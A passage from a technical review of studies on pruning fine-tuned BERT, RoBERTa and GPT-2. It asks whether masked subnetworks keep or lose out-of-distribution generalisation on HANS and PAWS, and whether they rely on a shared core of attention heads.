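- When the full model has itself been fine-tuned with product of experts, its subnetworks match it on ID and OOD data up to 70% sparsity, but do not beat it.
- At 90% sparsity, performance falls sharply.

Mask training did better than magnitude pruning in most cases. Mask training does not update the weights, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary fine-tuned BERT already contains a less biased solution to the task.

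The choice of baseline matters here. A mask trained with product of experts has had help that an ordinary fine-tuned BERT has not, so beating that BERT doesn't show that removing weights improves generalisation. The more informative comparison is with a full model fine-tuned with the same loss. Liu and colleagues give exact figures for this on two larger or better-trained relatives of BERT-base. All the masks in the table come from product-of-experts training on the ordinary fine-tuned model:

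| Model | RoBERTa-base, MNLI | RoBERTa-base, HANS | BERT-large, MNLI | BERT-large, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, ordinary loss | 87.1% | 68.3% | 86.8% | 69.4% |
| Full, product of experts | 86.6% | 76.2% | 86.3% | 76.3% |
| 50% sparsity | 85.4% | 75.2% | 85.5% | 75.4% |
| 70% sparsity | 83.5% | 68.6% | 77.5% | 60.2% |
| 70% sparsity, reached gradually from 50% | 84.4% | 72.0% | 84.8% | 70.2% |

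At 50% sparsity, the subnetworks beat the ordinary full model on HANS by about 6 or 7 points and score about a point below the debiased full model. Half the weights are evidently enough to keep nearly all of the gain from debiasing. At 70% sparsity, even with the better training schedule, they score 1 to 2 points below the debiased model on MNLI and 4 to 6 points below it on HANS. These gaps are 3 to 4% of the debiased model's lead over random guessing on MNLI and 16 to 23% on HANS. The generalisation gap that Du and colleagues described reappears when the debiased model is the baseline, although it is much smaller than theirs.

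Two other debiasing losses also improved OOD scores in most cases. One gives less weight to examples that the bias model gets right. The other smooths a teacher's predictions with the same formula as Du and colleagues' remedy, but takes the exponent from the bias model. This smoothing preserved more ID accuracy but improved OOD scores only mildly.

### A false gain on PAWS

For some methods, the PAWS score rises between 70% and 90% sparsity while the QQP score collapses. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the class imbalance in PAWS. Only 28.2% of the Quora pairs they use from PAWS are paraphrases, but the full model labels most of them as paraphrases, so a model so damaged by pruning that it answers more or less at random scores higher.

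They report F1 scores rather than accuracy to limit the problem. The F1 score for each class combines the share of the model's answers for that class that are right with the share of the class's members it finds. They average the two classes' scores, weighted by class size. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On these pairs, always answering "paraphrase" gives a weighted F1 of about 12%, compared with about 53% for guessing at random and about 60% for always answering "different".

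The exact figures for 90% sparsity, all from masks trained with product of experts, show how misleading the score can be:

| Mask training at 90% sparsity | MNLI | HANS | QQP (F1) | PAWS, Quora (F1) | FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scores of 0 or 0.02 | 72.1% | 52.6% | 71.6% | 55.7% | 49.6% | 27.5% |
| Starting scores equal to weight size | 72.6% | 52.8% | 77.1% | 46.5% | 72.8% | 46.7% |
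| The same, with sparsity rising from 70% to 90% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 79.5% | 46.6% | 79.0% | 51.7% |

The method in the top row is the worst on every test except PAWS, where it is the best by 9 points. Its 27.5% on the symmetric set is below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, probably because the model sometimes answers "not enough information", which is never correct there. Raising the sparsity gradually helps a good deal, so part of the decline at 90% sparsity comes from the difficulty of finding a good subnetwork rather than from having too few weights. Even then, HANS accuracy is only 6.7 points above chance.

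A higher PAWS score is therefore credible only if performance on QQP does not fall. Even then, the PAWS score will rise if the model answers "different" more often, whether or not it has learned to use word order.

### Pruning before fine-tuning, or instead of it

In the prune-then-fine-tune setting, Liu and colleagues find the mask with product-of-experts training, reset the surviving weights to their pre-trained values, and fine-tune them with the same settings as a full BERT. When fine-tuned with the ordinary loss, subnetworks from mask training still beat a full model trained with that loss on OOD data, so the choice of weights remains useful even after the weights are reset. Fine-tuning with product of experts instead clearly improves most of the subnetworks and brings them roughly level with the debiased full model.

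The remaining setting trains only the mask and leaves BERT's pre-trained weights unchanged. Below 50% sparsity, masks trained with the ordinary loss perform comparably to ordinary fully fine-tuned BERT, and masks trained with product of experts perform comparably to debiased fully fine-tuned BERT. Choosing which pre-trained weights to switch off is evidently enough for BERT to classify sentence pairs.

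If a mask can learn a whole task, then a subnetwork's robustness may come from mask training rather than from anything the full model had learned. This makes masks on a fine-tuned model harder to interpret.

Fine-tuning does seem to help. At 70% sparsity, masks trained on BERT without fine-tuning improved more slowly and reached lower final accuracy than masks trained on the fine-tuned model, especially on HANS. BERT after 20,000 steps of MNLI fine-tuning, about 55% of the full run, was nearly as good a starting point as the fully fine-tuned model. But a better starting point could lead to better masks even if the full model doesn't contain a separate, robust solution.

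### Masks trained on HANS

Liu and colleagues added OOD examples to the mask-training data to find out how robust a subnetwork could be. For MNLI, they added HANS's 30,000 training examples and tested on its separate evaluation set. Between 20% and 70% sparsity, subnetworks of the ordinary fine-tuned BERT reached nearly 100% on HANS, with MNLI accuracy close to the full model's. They conclude that "almost unbiased" subnetworks exist even in a biased BERT.

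It is correct that such a subnetwork exists, since some selection of the frozen weights does solve HANS. But this is much weaker evidence of what the biased model had learned, for several reasons.

A mask that removes 70% of 84 million weights can encode about 74 million bits, far more than the 30,000 bits needed to store the labels of the 30,000 HANS examples. The mask can't simply memorise the test set, whose sentences are different, but HANS sentences come from a small number of templates, and a mask that has learned the templates would do very well.

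Masks trained the same way on a BERT that has only been pre-trained also reach very high HANS accuracy, though with lower MNLI scores. BERT's pre-trained weights have never been trained on entailment, so the ability to do well on HANS can't be left over from fine-tuning on MNLI.

Liu and colleagues also reset the weights of these subnetworks and fine-tuned them with the ordinary loss. At 50% sparsity, HANS accuracy was still nearly 90%. They report using the HANS examples only to train the mask, so the mask must have retained what was learned from them, which is good evidence that a mask can store a solution.

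The differences between test sets also fit this reading. The OOD-trained masks fell well short of 100% on PAWS. Tu and colleagues had seen the same difference when they trained whole models directly on about 12,000 examples from each set. All their models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more complex. The masks' scores may therefore reflect how easy each test set is to learn more than what BERT contained. For the symmetric FEVER sets, which have no training examples, Liu and colleagues used 708 development examples copied ten times, and the gain on version 2 was limited.

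The existence of a subnetwork that solves HANS is also not evidence that the full model uses the same weights in the same way. The full model runs with all its weights active and follows the heuristic much of the time. Experiments that fit masks to one chosen grammar rule in small transformers have the same problem.

### Other studies of debiasing masks

The closest independent test, *Debiasing Masks* (Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022), appeared in the same month. It also trained masks over the individual weights of a frozen, fine-tuned BERT-base, for 12 epochs, and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. Its debiasing loss gives less weight to examples that a weak model already solves. In the version shown below, the weak model is a tiny two-layer BERT, so researchers don't have to describe the shortcut by hand.

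| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | FEVER | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 84.4% | 62.0% | 92.1% | 44.3% | 85.7% | 64.1% |
| Mask, ordinary loss | 83.2% | 64.2% | 90.9% | 37.6% | 84.7% | 63.3% |
| Mask, debiasing loss | 82.2% | 67.9% | 89.6% | 44.3% | 85.0% | 63.4% |
| Full model retrained with debiasing loss | 83.0% | 67.8% | 88.8% | 43.5% | 85.7% | 65.8% |

The mask trained with the ordinary loss raises accuracy on HANS by 2.2 points, consistent with the small gain Liu and colleagues found. But it lowers accuracy on PAWS by 6.7 points, whereas Liu and colleagues saw a slight improvement. Meissner and colleagues conclude that pruning alone does not debias the model. With the debiasing loss, the mask does about as well on HANS as retraining the whole model, but it does not improve accuracy on the symmetric set.

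Their masks also trade one kind of OOD accuracy for another. On a set of MNLI entailment pairs whose hypotheses contain words like "not", the full model scores 78.5%, but the mask that reached 67.9% on HANS scores only 74.0%. When they instead used a weak model that sees only the hypothesis, the mask scored 79.0% on the negation set and 64.3% on HANS. One fine-tuned BERT contains subnetworks with quite different weaknesses, and the loss determines which of them the search finds.

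Similar results exist for other tasks. Si, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Compressing and Debiasing Vision-Language Pre-Trained Models for Visual Question Answering*, found sparse subnetworks that are competitive with a debiased full model on two OOD sets of questions about images. Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, report that ordinarily trained networks typically contain an unbiased subnetwork that needs no further fine-tuning. Their search relied on training data without the shortcut.

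De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, removed that requirement. They trained masks over whole neurons or image filters on the original biased data, giving more weight to examples where the shortcut fails. One of their models is a BERT that classifies online comments as toxic or not, and its shortcut is the mention of a sensitive topic. They report that accuracy on the group of comments where the model does worst was 59.6% for the full model and 67.9% for the mask at the end of training. It was 80.4% when they used a validation set to pick the best mask from the whole run. More than half of the improvement came from using the validation set to select the mask.

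They also compared pruning methods on images of digits whose background colour corresponds to the digit in 99% of the training data. On test images without that correspondence, the full model scored 88.9%. A subnetwork selected by a learned mask scored 91.9%, or 96.0% with extra weight on the counterexamples. Magnitude pruning, which removes the filters with the smallest weights, did not improve on the full model at any sparsity when used without retraining.

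The search doesn't always succeed, either. In another image task, where the shortcut held for 99% of the training images, the masked model scored 23.1% and the full model 26.9%. De Moura Matos and colleagues note that their method can work only if the full model already contains an unbiased subnetwork.

### Why the two BERT studies disagree

Liu and colleagues point out that their conclusion differs from that of Du and colleagues, and list differences in scope, but don't explain the opposite results. The designs differ in several ways:

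| | Du and colleagues | Liu and colleagues, pruning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| When weights are removed | During fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| Surviving weights | Keep training | Frozen in mask training, keep training in magnitude pruning |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, except when testing remedies | Cross-entropy or product of experts |
| Training of the full model, MNLI | 5 epochs | 3 epochs with the ordinary loss |
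| Training of the pruned model, MNLI | 5 epochs in total | The same 3, then up to 5 more |
| Learning rate, MNLI | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |
| Score on PAWS | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |

The debiasing loss accounts for the large OOD gains. Du and colleagues found drops on HANS when they pruned with plain cross-entropy, and accuracy partly recovered when they used losses that give easy examples less weight. But the choice of loss can't fully explain the difference between the studies, because Liu and colleagues also found slight gains with cross-entropy. The switch to mask training can't fully explain it either, because magnitude pruning with cross-entropy gave slight gains too. It is still unclear why cross-entropy pruning lowered HANS accuracy by 4 to 8 points in one study and seemed to help a little in the other.

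Training length is the most likely reason. Tu and colleagues averaged 62.5% on HANS when they fine-tuned an unpruned BERT-base for up to 20 epochs, compared with an earlier published figure of 53.8%. Du and colleagues knew of this effect and trained every model for five epochs. This equalised total training time, but pruning was still removing weights during those epochs, so the pruned models had less time to learn with their final set of weights, and BERT takes longest to fit the counterexamples that matter for HANS.

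In the other study, the pruned models had the advantage of extra training. Mask training on MNLI adds five epochs to the full model's three. Magnitude pruning removes a tenth of the weights every half epoch and stops at the target sparsity, so a 20%-sparse subnetwork gets one extra epoch and a 70%-sparse one gets three and a half. Because training time increases with sparsity, the plots can't separate their effects.

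There is a precedent for mistaking one for the other. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, trained an image classifier on exactly the schedule used for pruning but removed no weights. It generalised as well as the pruned networks, down to those with only about 1% of their weights left. In that experiment, the longer training accounted for the whole benefit. (They measured error on ordinary test images. When they added wrong labels to the training data, removing weights did help by itself.)

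Checkpoint selection may add to the subnetworks' advantage. When Liu and colleagues train masks on a fine-tuned BERT, they choose the checkpoint with the best ID score from the last 30% of training. They adopted this rule because early checkpoints at low sparsity had good ID scores but generalised poorly. The rule doesn't use OOD scores directly, but OOD results influenced its design, and they don't describe a similar rule for the full model.

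Longer training doesn't explain every result. Meissner and colleagues trained their masks for 12 epochs with an ordinary loss, and PAWS accuracy fell, whereas Tu and colleagues raised it by fine-tuning the weights for longer. Training a mask for longer may not have the same effect as training the weights for longer.

Neither BERT study tests whether longer training explains the subnetworks' small gain on HANS with cross-entropy. Testing this would require fine-tuning an unpruned BERT with the same loss for as many epochs as the full model and the mask took together. If it matched or beat the subnetworks, the gain would be due to training time rather than pruning.

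## Twelve pruned versions of one fine-tuned BERT

Liu and colleagues' masks have an entry for each of 84 million weights, enough to learn a task by training the mask alone. Bhaskar and colleagues use masks with only 156 entries, one for each attention head and feed-forward block in BERT-base. They chose whole heads partly because masks over individual weights can produce behaviour quite unlike the original model's. They pruned one fine-tuned BERT twelve times at the same sparsity, changing only the random seed of the pruning run. The twelve subnetworks score nearly the same on MNLI but very differently on HANS.

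### The full model and what replaces a missing head

They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for five epochs, reaching 83.3% accuracy, and then froze its weights. They focus on the four non-entailment subcases of HANS on which it does best: subject-object swaps (86.7%), prepositional phrases (73.5%), clauses under a verb (33.4%) and clauses under *if* (33.0%). The score on swaps is unusually high, since the best of the hundred BERTs that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned got 66%. On this subcase, at least, pruning could therefore lower the model's score much further than it could for most fine-tuned BERTs.

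Let h(x) be a head's output on input x, h̄ its average output over the training data, and z its mask entry. The subnetwork uses

z · h(x) + (1 − z) · h̄.

The head works as usual when z = 1. When z = 0, *mean ablation* replaces its output with a constant that is the same for every sentence. The alternative, zero ablation, replaces the output with zeros, which can give later layers inputs unlike any they met in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that with zero ablation, the model needed to keep more of its parts to perform well.

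The mean isn't a neutral replacement either. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that replacing an output deletes information about the input and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant that does the least damage. In GPT-2, on a task of completing sentences with the right name, the best constant typically did a third as much damage as the mean and a ninth as much as zero. The extra damage from the mean and zero came from the replacement values, not the missing information.

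This could matter more on HANS than on MNLI, because the averages come from MNLI's training data and may suit HANS's short, template-built sentences less well. Some of the lost HANS accuracy could come from that mismatch. Bhaskar and colleagues did not try other constants.

### Training the mask

The loss is the KL divergence between the subnetwork's label probabilities and the full model's on MNLI, and it does not use the correct labels. The method comes from *Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models* (Xia, Zhong and Chen, 2022), which also trained the surviving weights, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues train only the mask.

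Instead of the straight-through estimator, they use *hard concrete* masks, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) introduced in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*. These masks get a usable gradient by adding random noise. Each prunable part has one learnable number, log α. At every training step, the program draws a random u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)

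z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

The value s lies between 0 and 1, so 1.2s − 0.1 lies between −0.1 and 1.1. Clipping turns everything below 0 into exactly 0 and everything above 1 into exactly 1. The constant β controls how strongly the values bunch at the two ends. With log α = 0 and β = 0.5, for example, z is exactly 0 in 23% of draws, exactly 1 in another 23%, and somewhere in between in the rest. Those in-between values let a gradient reach log α. The chance that a part is at least partly on also has a simple formula,

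P(z > 0) = sigmoid(log α + β log 11),

and adding it up over all parts gives the expected size of the subnetwork.

That expected size makes it possible to aim for a particular sparsity. If c is the current sparsity and T the target, the training adds a penalty

λ₁(c − T) + λ₂(c − T)²

to the loss, a method that *Structured Pruning of Large Language Models* (2019) describes. Gradient descent changes the mask to make the total smaller, while gradient ascent changes λ₁ and λ₂ to make it larger. The pressure therefore builds for as long as the subnetwork misses its target. (This way of setting up the problem is still in use. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from it too.)

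For 50% sparsity, the target rises steadily from zero over 9,000 steps and then stays constant for 300 more. At 128 examples a step, this is about three passes over MNLI. A threshold then turns every mask entry into 0 or 1. Changing a learning rate by a factor of three was enough to make the procedure unstable. Bhaskar and colleagues always used the last mask of a run, so they did not favour any subnetwork by picking a good checkpoint.

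The masks could remove feed-forward blocks but never did in BERT. At 50% sparsity they removed about 78 of the 144 attention heads, and at 70% about 109. Those heads hold only about 18% and 25% of the weights in BERT's layers.

### Rare cases barely affect the loss

Removing a head that matters only in rare cases barely raises the loss on in-distribution data, so mask training does little to preserve it. McCoy and colleagues found that 58 of the 392,702 examples in MNLI's training set contradict the constituent heuristic, which means that one appears about every 53 steps of mask training.

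Suppose a head matters only for those 58 examples, and removing it raises the KL divergence by 3 on each, a drastic change. The average loss rises by 58 × 3 / 392,702, or about 0.0004. If removing a second head raises the divergence by just 0.01 on every example, the average loss rises by 0.01, over 20 times as much. If only one of the two can stay, the mask should keep the second. Even if the first head mattered for all 727 counterexamples to word overlap that Tu and colleagues counted, removing it would raise the average loss by only 0.006.

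The argument also implies differences between seeds. If several heads each matter only for rare cases, removing any of them barely affects overall performance, and which ones survive can depend on noise in training. The resulting subnetworks would agree on MNLI but differ on HANS. At higher sparsity, all of these heads would be pruned.

Copying the full model's predictions doesn't avoid the problem, because the full model's ability to handle swapped subjects and objects affects its predictions only on sentences that require it. But the argument applies only to heads with a narrow role. If a head that tracks subjects and objects also helps with many ordinary MNLI sentences, removing it will raise the loss noticeably. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much OOD accuracy survives.

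A direct test would train masks on MNLI with the counterexamples repeated many times, but Bhaskar and colleagues did not run one. The nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, whose masks did better on HANS when the loss gave more weight to counterexamples, although those masks covered individual weights. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) trains the mask on the generalisation test itself. This can show whether a model contains a subnetwork that generalises, but not whether ordinary pruning would keep it.

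### At 50% sparsity, similar on MNLI and different on HANS

At 50% sparsity, all twelve subnetworks score within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI. On the HANS subcase that tests clauses under *if*, their scores range from 4.1% to 50.2%. Each HANS subcase has 1,000 examples, so the standard error of a score is at most 1.6 points, too small to explain this range. Differences between fine-tuning runs can't explain it either, because all twelve subnetworks share the same underlying weights.

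The subnetworks also keep different abilities. Two of them illustrate this:

| Model | Subject-object swap | Clause under *if* |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| Subnetwork 5 | 19.5% | 50.2% |
| Subnetwork 8 | 41.4% | 18.0% |

Another, subnetwork 2, does well on clauses under *if* but not on clauses under a verb, although both belong to the constituent heuristic.

Subnetwork 5 beats the full model on clauses under *if* by 17 points, so pruning can remove a source of errors as well as an ability. This fits the finding of Meissner and colleagues that one fine-tuned BERT contains subnetworks with different weaknesses. But subnetwork 5's MNLI score does not distinguish it from the other subnetworks, and it loses 67 points on swaps.

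### At 70% sparsity, MNLI suffers too

At 70% sparsity, nearly all the subnetworks score close to zero on almost every non-entailment subcase. They reach 74 to 76% accuracy on MNLI, which Bhaskar and colleagues call respectable. That is 7 to 9 points below the full model, a loss of 15 to 19% of its lead over random guessing, and anyone who measured MNLI accuracy would notice it. The loss on HANS is much larger, but the results at 50% sparsity are better evidence that ID accuracy can hide the damage.

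Average OOD accuracy declines fairly smoothly between the two as more heads are removed, and no subnetwork sparser than 30% generalises as well as the full model. These intermediate results come from three seeds, not twelve. Removing 30% of the parts means removing about 47 heads. Du and colleagues already saw lower HANS accuracy after removing 28, while the weights were still being trained.

### QQP and PAWS

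A BERT fine-tuned on QQP scores 91.2% on that task, and the out-of-distribution test uses 8,696 PAWS pairs that are not paraphrases. The results follow the same pattern. At 30% sparsity, the twelve subnetworks stay within 2 to 3 points of the full model on QQP, but their accuracy on PAWS varies. At 60%, they get almost none of the PAWS pairs right.

The full model, however, gets only 14.8% of these pairs right. It labels the other 85% as paraphrases, as a model using the word-overlap shortcut would. Pruning could therefore lower accuracy by at most 15 points, so this experiment adds little to the HANS experiment.

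### RoBERTa has more to lose

The results for RoBERTa-base are more convincing, because the full model does well on all four HANS subcases. Bhaskar and colleagues again made twelve subnetworks at 50% sparsity:

| Test | Full model | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, familiar genres | 87.5% | 84.1% | 85.8% | 84.9% | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| MNLI, new genres | 87.2% | 84.1% | 85.7% | 84.8% | 0.4 | 2.4 |
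| Subject-object swap | 99.4% | 46.0% | 87.0% | 67.4% | 12.2 | 32.0 |
| Prepositional phrase | 93.2% | 52.2% | 86.4% | 69.1% | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| Clause under *if* | 83.1% | 45.6% | 79.8% | 62.2% | 11.0 | 20.9 |
| Clause under a verb | 72.6% | 42.3% | 75.6% | 60.4% | 9.6 | 12.2 |

Pruning lowers scores by an average of under 3 points on MNLI and between 12 and 32 points on the four HANS subcases. On three of those subcases, even the best subnetwork does worse than the full model. These losses don't show up on the new genres in MNLI, where scores fall as little as on the familiar genres and vary as little from seed to seed.

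### GPT-2 and the label problem

GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters and processes text only from left to right. Even after ten epochs of fine-tuning, it did poorly on HANS, scoring above 30% on only one non-entailment subcase, clauses under *if*. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore added two subcases where the right answer is entailment. One has clauses under words like *since* or *because*, so "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" entails "The banker ran". The other has a relative clause attached to the object.

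The table gives the mean of twelve subnetworks at each sparsity, with the range in brackets:

| Test | Right answer | Full model | 40% sparsity | 60% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | any of three | 82.0% | 79.4% (78.7–80.3) | 75.5% (74.3–76.9) |
| Clause under *if* | non-entailment | 47.4% | 26.9% (17.8–36.3) | 33.9% (16.8–51.9) |
| Clause under *since* | entailment | 88.8% | 92.0% (85.0–98.6) | 79.9% (57.9–92.0) |
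| Relative clause on object | entailment | 100.0% | 98.1% (96.4–99.7) | 85.3% (66.3–97.8) |

At 40% sparsity, the results resemble BERT's. From 40% to 60%, accuracy on clauses under *if* rises by 7 points while accuracy on the two entailment subcases falls by 12 to 13 points, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that heavier pruning restored some of the ability.

Averaging the *if* and *since* scores helps to separate ability from label preference, because a model that treats the two kinds of sentence alike averages 50% whichever label it prefers. The average is 68% for full GPT-2, 59% at 40% sparsity and 57% at 60%. The pruned models are therefore no better than the full model at telling *if* from *since*. They answer "entailment" less often, which helps on one subcase and hurts on the other. The 7-point rise is also uncertain, since individual subnetworks at 60% sparsity differ by up to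 35 points. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may have learned heuristics that favour contradiction as well as ones that favour entailment, but they leave the explanation open.

### Does BERT lose an ability or change its preferred label?

BERT's results need the same check. The correct answer in all four of its HANS subcases is "non-entailment", so a subnetwork that had merely become more likely to answer "entailment" would lose accuracy on all of them.

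Bhaskar and colleagues also plot the scores for every HANS subcase. At 70% sparsity, the BERT subnetworks score slightly higher than the full model where entailment is the right answer, so they do answer "entailment" more often on HANS. But this gain is much smaller than the loss on swaps, where the score falls from 86.7% to almost zero, and the subnetworks' answers no longer separate the valid cases from the invalid ones.

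This preference for "entailment" must be largely confined to pairs with many shared words, which is how a model that follows the overlap heuristic behaves. Only a third of MNLI's examples have that label, so a model that chose it regardless of the input could not score 74 to 76%.

At 50% sparsity, a shift in label preference explains even less. Such a shift should move all the non-entailment subcases in the same direction, but subnetwork 5 is better than subnetwork 8 on clauses under *if* and worse on swaps. The subnetworks also don't seem to gain on clauses under *if* by rejecting every subordinate clause, since they stay close to the full model on the entailment subcases.

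Accuracy can't show whether a pruned model keeps some of the ability in its label probabilities. The model might call both a valid and an invalid pair "entailment" but still give the valid one a higher probability, in which case moving the cut-off between the labels would recover some accuracy. Testing this would require the probabilities, and the paper gives only accuracies.

### Why these masks hurt HANS and Liu's did not

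Liu and colleagues also trained masks on frozen BERTs, and with an ordinary loss their subnetworks did slightly better on HANS than the full model. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

The first is how much a mask can learn. A mask with 156 entries holds at most 156 bits, so it can choose among the full model's heads but can hardly store a new solution. Liu and colleagues used much larger masks, which can store one, and trained them on the correct labels. Bhaskar and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about what pruning preserves from an existing model, while Liu and colleagues' results are better evidence about what mask training can add.

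The full models also differed before pruning. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs for three epochs and Bhaskar and colleagues for five, and the Bhaskar model scored high enough on swaps and prepositional phrases that pruning could lower those scores a lot. Nobody has pruned the same fine-tuned BERT in both ways, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

The frozen weights probably account for much of the drop in MNLI accuracy at 70% sparsity. Xia and colleagues, who retrained the weights, cut BERT's layers from 85 million parameters to 26 million and still got 84.9% on MNLI. With 4.4 million left, they got 80.6%, more than Bhaskar and colleagues' subnetworks got with about three quarters of the weights. Xia and colleagues tested on ordinary benchmark data, so their results don't show whether retraining would also restore the lost HANS accuracy. Du and colleagues' results suggest that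 training on in-distribution data during pruning isn't enough to do so.

Bhaskar and colleagues did not compare their masks with random ones that score equally well on MNLI, so the low HANS scores could come from the way the masks were trained or from the loss of so many heads, whichever they were. The choice of heads does matter, because subnetworks from different seeds had very different HANS scores despite being the same size and scoring similarly on MNLI. This result does not establish which heads the subnetworks share or whether those heads implement the heuristic.

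### Larger models since 2024

Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion or more parameters may generalise differently. No one seems to have repeated their experiment on a larger fine-tuned model, with many pruning seeds and a test where a known shortcut fails. Later studies cover parts of such an experiment.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) trained masks with five seeds on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, for the name-completion task that Li and Janson used. The surviving heads were highly consistent across seeds. This is compatible with the argument about rare cases. The examples in this task all follow one pattern and need much the same heads, while those in MNLI are far more varied. Removing the shared heads would raise the loss on most name-completion examples, so which heads survive depends less on chance.

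*GPrune-LLM* (2026) compares two pruning methods on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, running each with three seeds and keeping half the model. It measures perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on two text collections. With one method, the standard deviation across seeds was 2.6% of the mean on the first collection and 5.4% on the second. With the other, it was just over 1% on both. So in a large model too, the seed can matter more on one dataset than on another, but not with every method. Neither collection tests whether the model relies on a shortcut.

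*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect several different subnetworks to do equally well on the same data. It proves that, under its assumptions, a model can contain several sets of internal connections that overlap little and all reproduce its behaviour on a task. The number of possible sets grows so fast with the size of the model that some are bound to produce nearly the same output. If the full model scores its answer clearly above the alternatives, small differences in output don't change that answer. The proof covers agreement on one task and doesn't limit how much the outputs of the same sets can differ on other data.

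*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) uses Bhaskar and colleagues' pruning algorithm to study whether a model reuses attention heads from one language when it learns another. It trains a model on an artificial formal language, finds the subnetwork of heads that matter for that language, and then trains the model on natural language. The heads outside the subnetwork performed poorly on natural language by themselves, which suggests that the model reuses the heads inside it. But the subnetwork alone did not match the full model, so some of the other heads had become useful too.

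## Which attention heads the generalisation depends on

Bhaskar and colleagues also compared which heads survive in the twelve pruned versions of their BERT. Subnetworks that match on MNLI but differ on HANS might be separate solutions inside one model, in which case a better pruning method could keep the one that generalises and discard the rest. If they instead share a common base and differ in what they add to it, pruning would have to keep both.

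### Competing subnetworks or a shared core

The idea of separate solutions comes from research on *grokking*. A network that groks fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly starts to generalise. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied this in a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Each input was a list of 40 numbers, all either 1 or −1. The correct answer was the product of the numbers at three fixed positions, and the network had to learn which positions from 1,000 examples.

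To measure how much of the network was in use, Merrill and colleagues removed neurons, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, for as long as every prediction stayed the same. The number of neurons left fell by orders of magnitude as the network began to generalise. Five runs ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Eight neurons can compute the product of three signs directly, one for each combination of signs, and Merrill and colleagues also give a construction with six.

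Those few neurons were largely inactive while the network was only fitting its training data. Shortly before the network generalised, their weights grew rapidly while those of the other neurons decayed. Afterwards, the small group alone could reproduce the network's test predictions, and the remaining neurons became worse at this. Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between a dense subnetwork that generalises badly and a largely separate, sparse one that generalises well.

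Fine-tuned BERT behaves similarly. Its accuracy on MNLI levels off long before its accuracy on HANS starts to rise. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore tested the competition account against an alternative they call the *heuristic core*. On this account, the model first learns a set of heads that compute shallow features, such as which words the two sentences share. It generalises later by adding heads that use those features to compute something more complex.

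The two accounts lead to different expectations:

| | Competing subnetworks | Heuristic core |
|---|---|---|
| Heads shared by subnetworks that generalise differently | Few or none | A common set in all of them |
| Size of the subnetwork needed as generalisation improves | Falls | Rises |
| OOD accuracy after removing the shallow heads | Stays the same or improves | Falls |

### Nine heads in every subnetwork

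Nine attention heads appear in all 24 MNLI subnetworks, the twelve at 50% sparsity and the twelve at 70%. If each of the sparser twelve had kept a random 30% of the heads, the expected number shared by all of them would be

144 × 0.3¹² ≈ 0.00008.

The true figure for chance is lower still, because these subnetworks kept only about 35 of the 144 heads.

Most heads that survive heavy pruning also survive lighter pruning. For each head, Bhaskar and colleagues counted how many of the twelve subnetworks at each of the two sparsities contain it, and the rank correlation between the two counts is 0.82. Eighteen heads, including the nine, appear in every subnetwork at 50% sparsity. Another 32 heads appear in none of the 24 subnetworks, which accounts for part of the correlation.

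The QQP model gives similar results. The same eight heads appear in every subnetwork, and the correlation is 0.74. Five of those eight are also among the nine for MNLI, whereas random choice would give an overlap of half a head on average. Both models started from the same pre-trained BERT, so these heads may already have compared words before fine-tuning. Bhaskar and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it.

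Greater overlap than chance is only weak evidence against competing subnetworks, though. All the MNLI masks were trained to reproduce one model's predictions on one dataset, so any head that matters for ordinary MNLI examples should survive in most of them. Heads that do basic processing of the input would be shared even if separate subnetworks did everything else. The overlap rules out fully disjoint subnetworks, but some of the other heads could still compete.

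### Effective size during fine-tuning

The second test measures how the model's *effective size* changes during fine-tuning. Bhaskar and colleagues define effective size on a dataset as the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy there is within 3 points of the full model's. They pruned copies of BERT saved at different stages of fine-tuning to sparsities of 5%, 10%, 15% and so on, with three seeds. For each copy, they recorded the highest sparsity at which the subnetworks, on average, stayed within 3 points.

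On MNLI, the effective size hardly changed during fine-tuning. On the HANS subcases, it rose steeply as the model began to generalise, and it also rose on an equal mixture of MNLI and HANS. QQP and PAWS showed the same pattern. The subnetworks from the last checkpoint before generalisation began already contained the nine shared heads. This is consistent with a model that keeps its early heads and adds to them, the opposite of what Merrill and colleagues saw.

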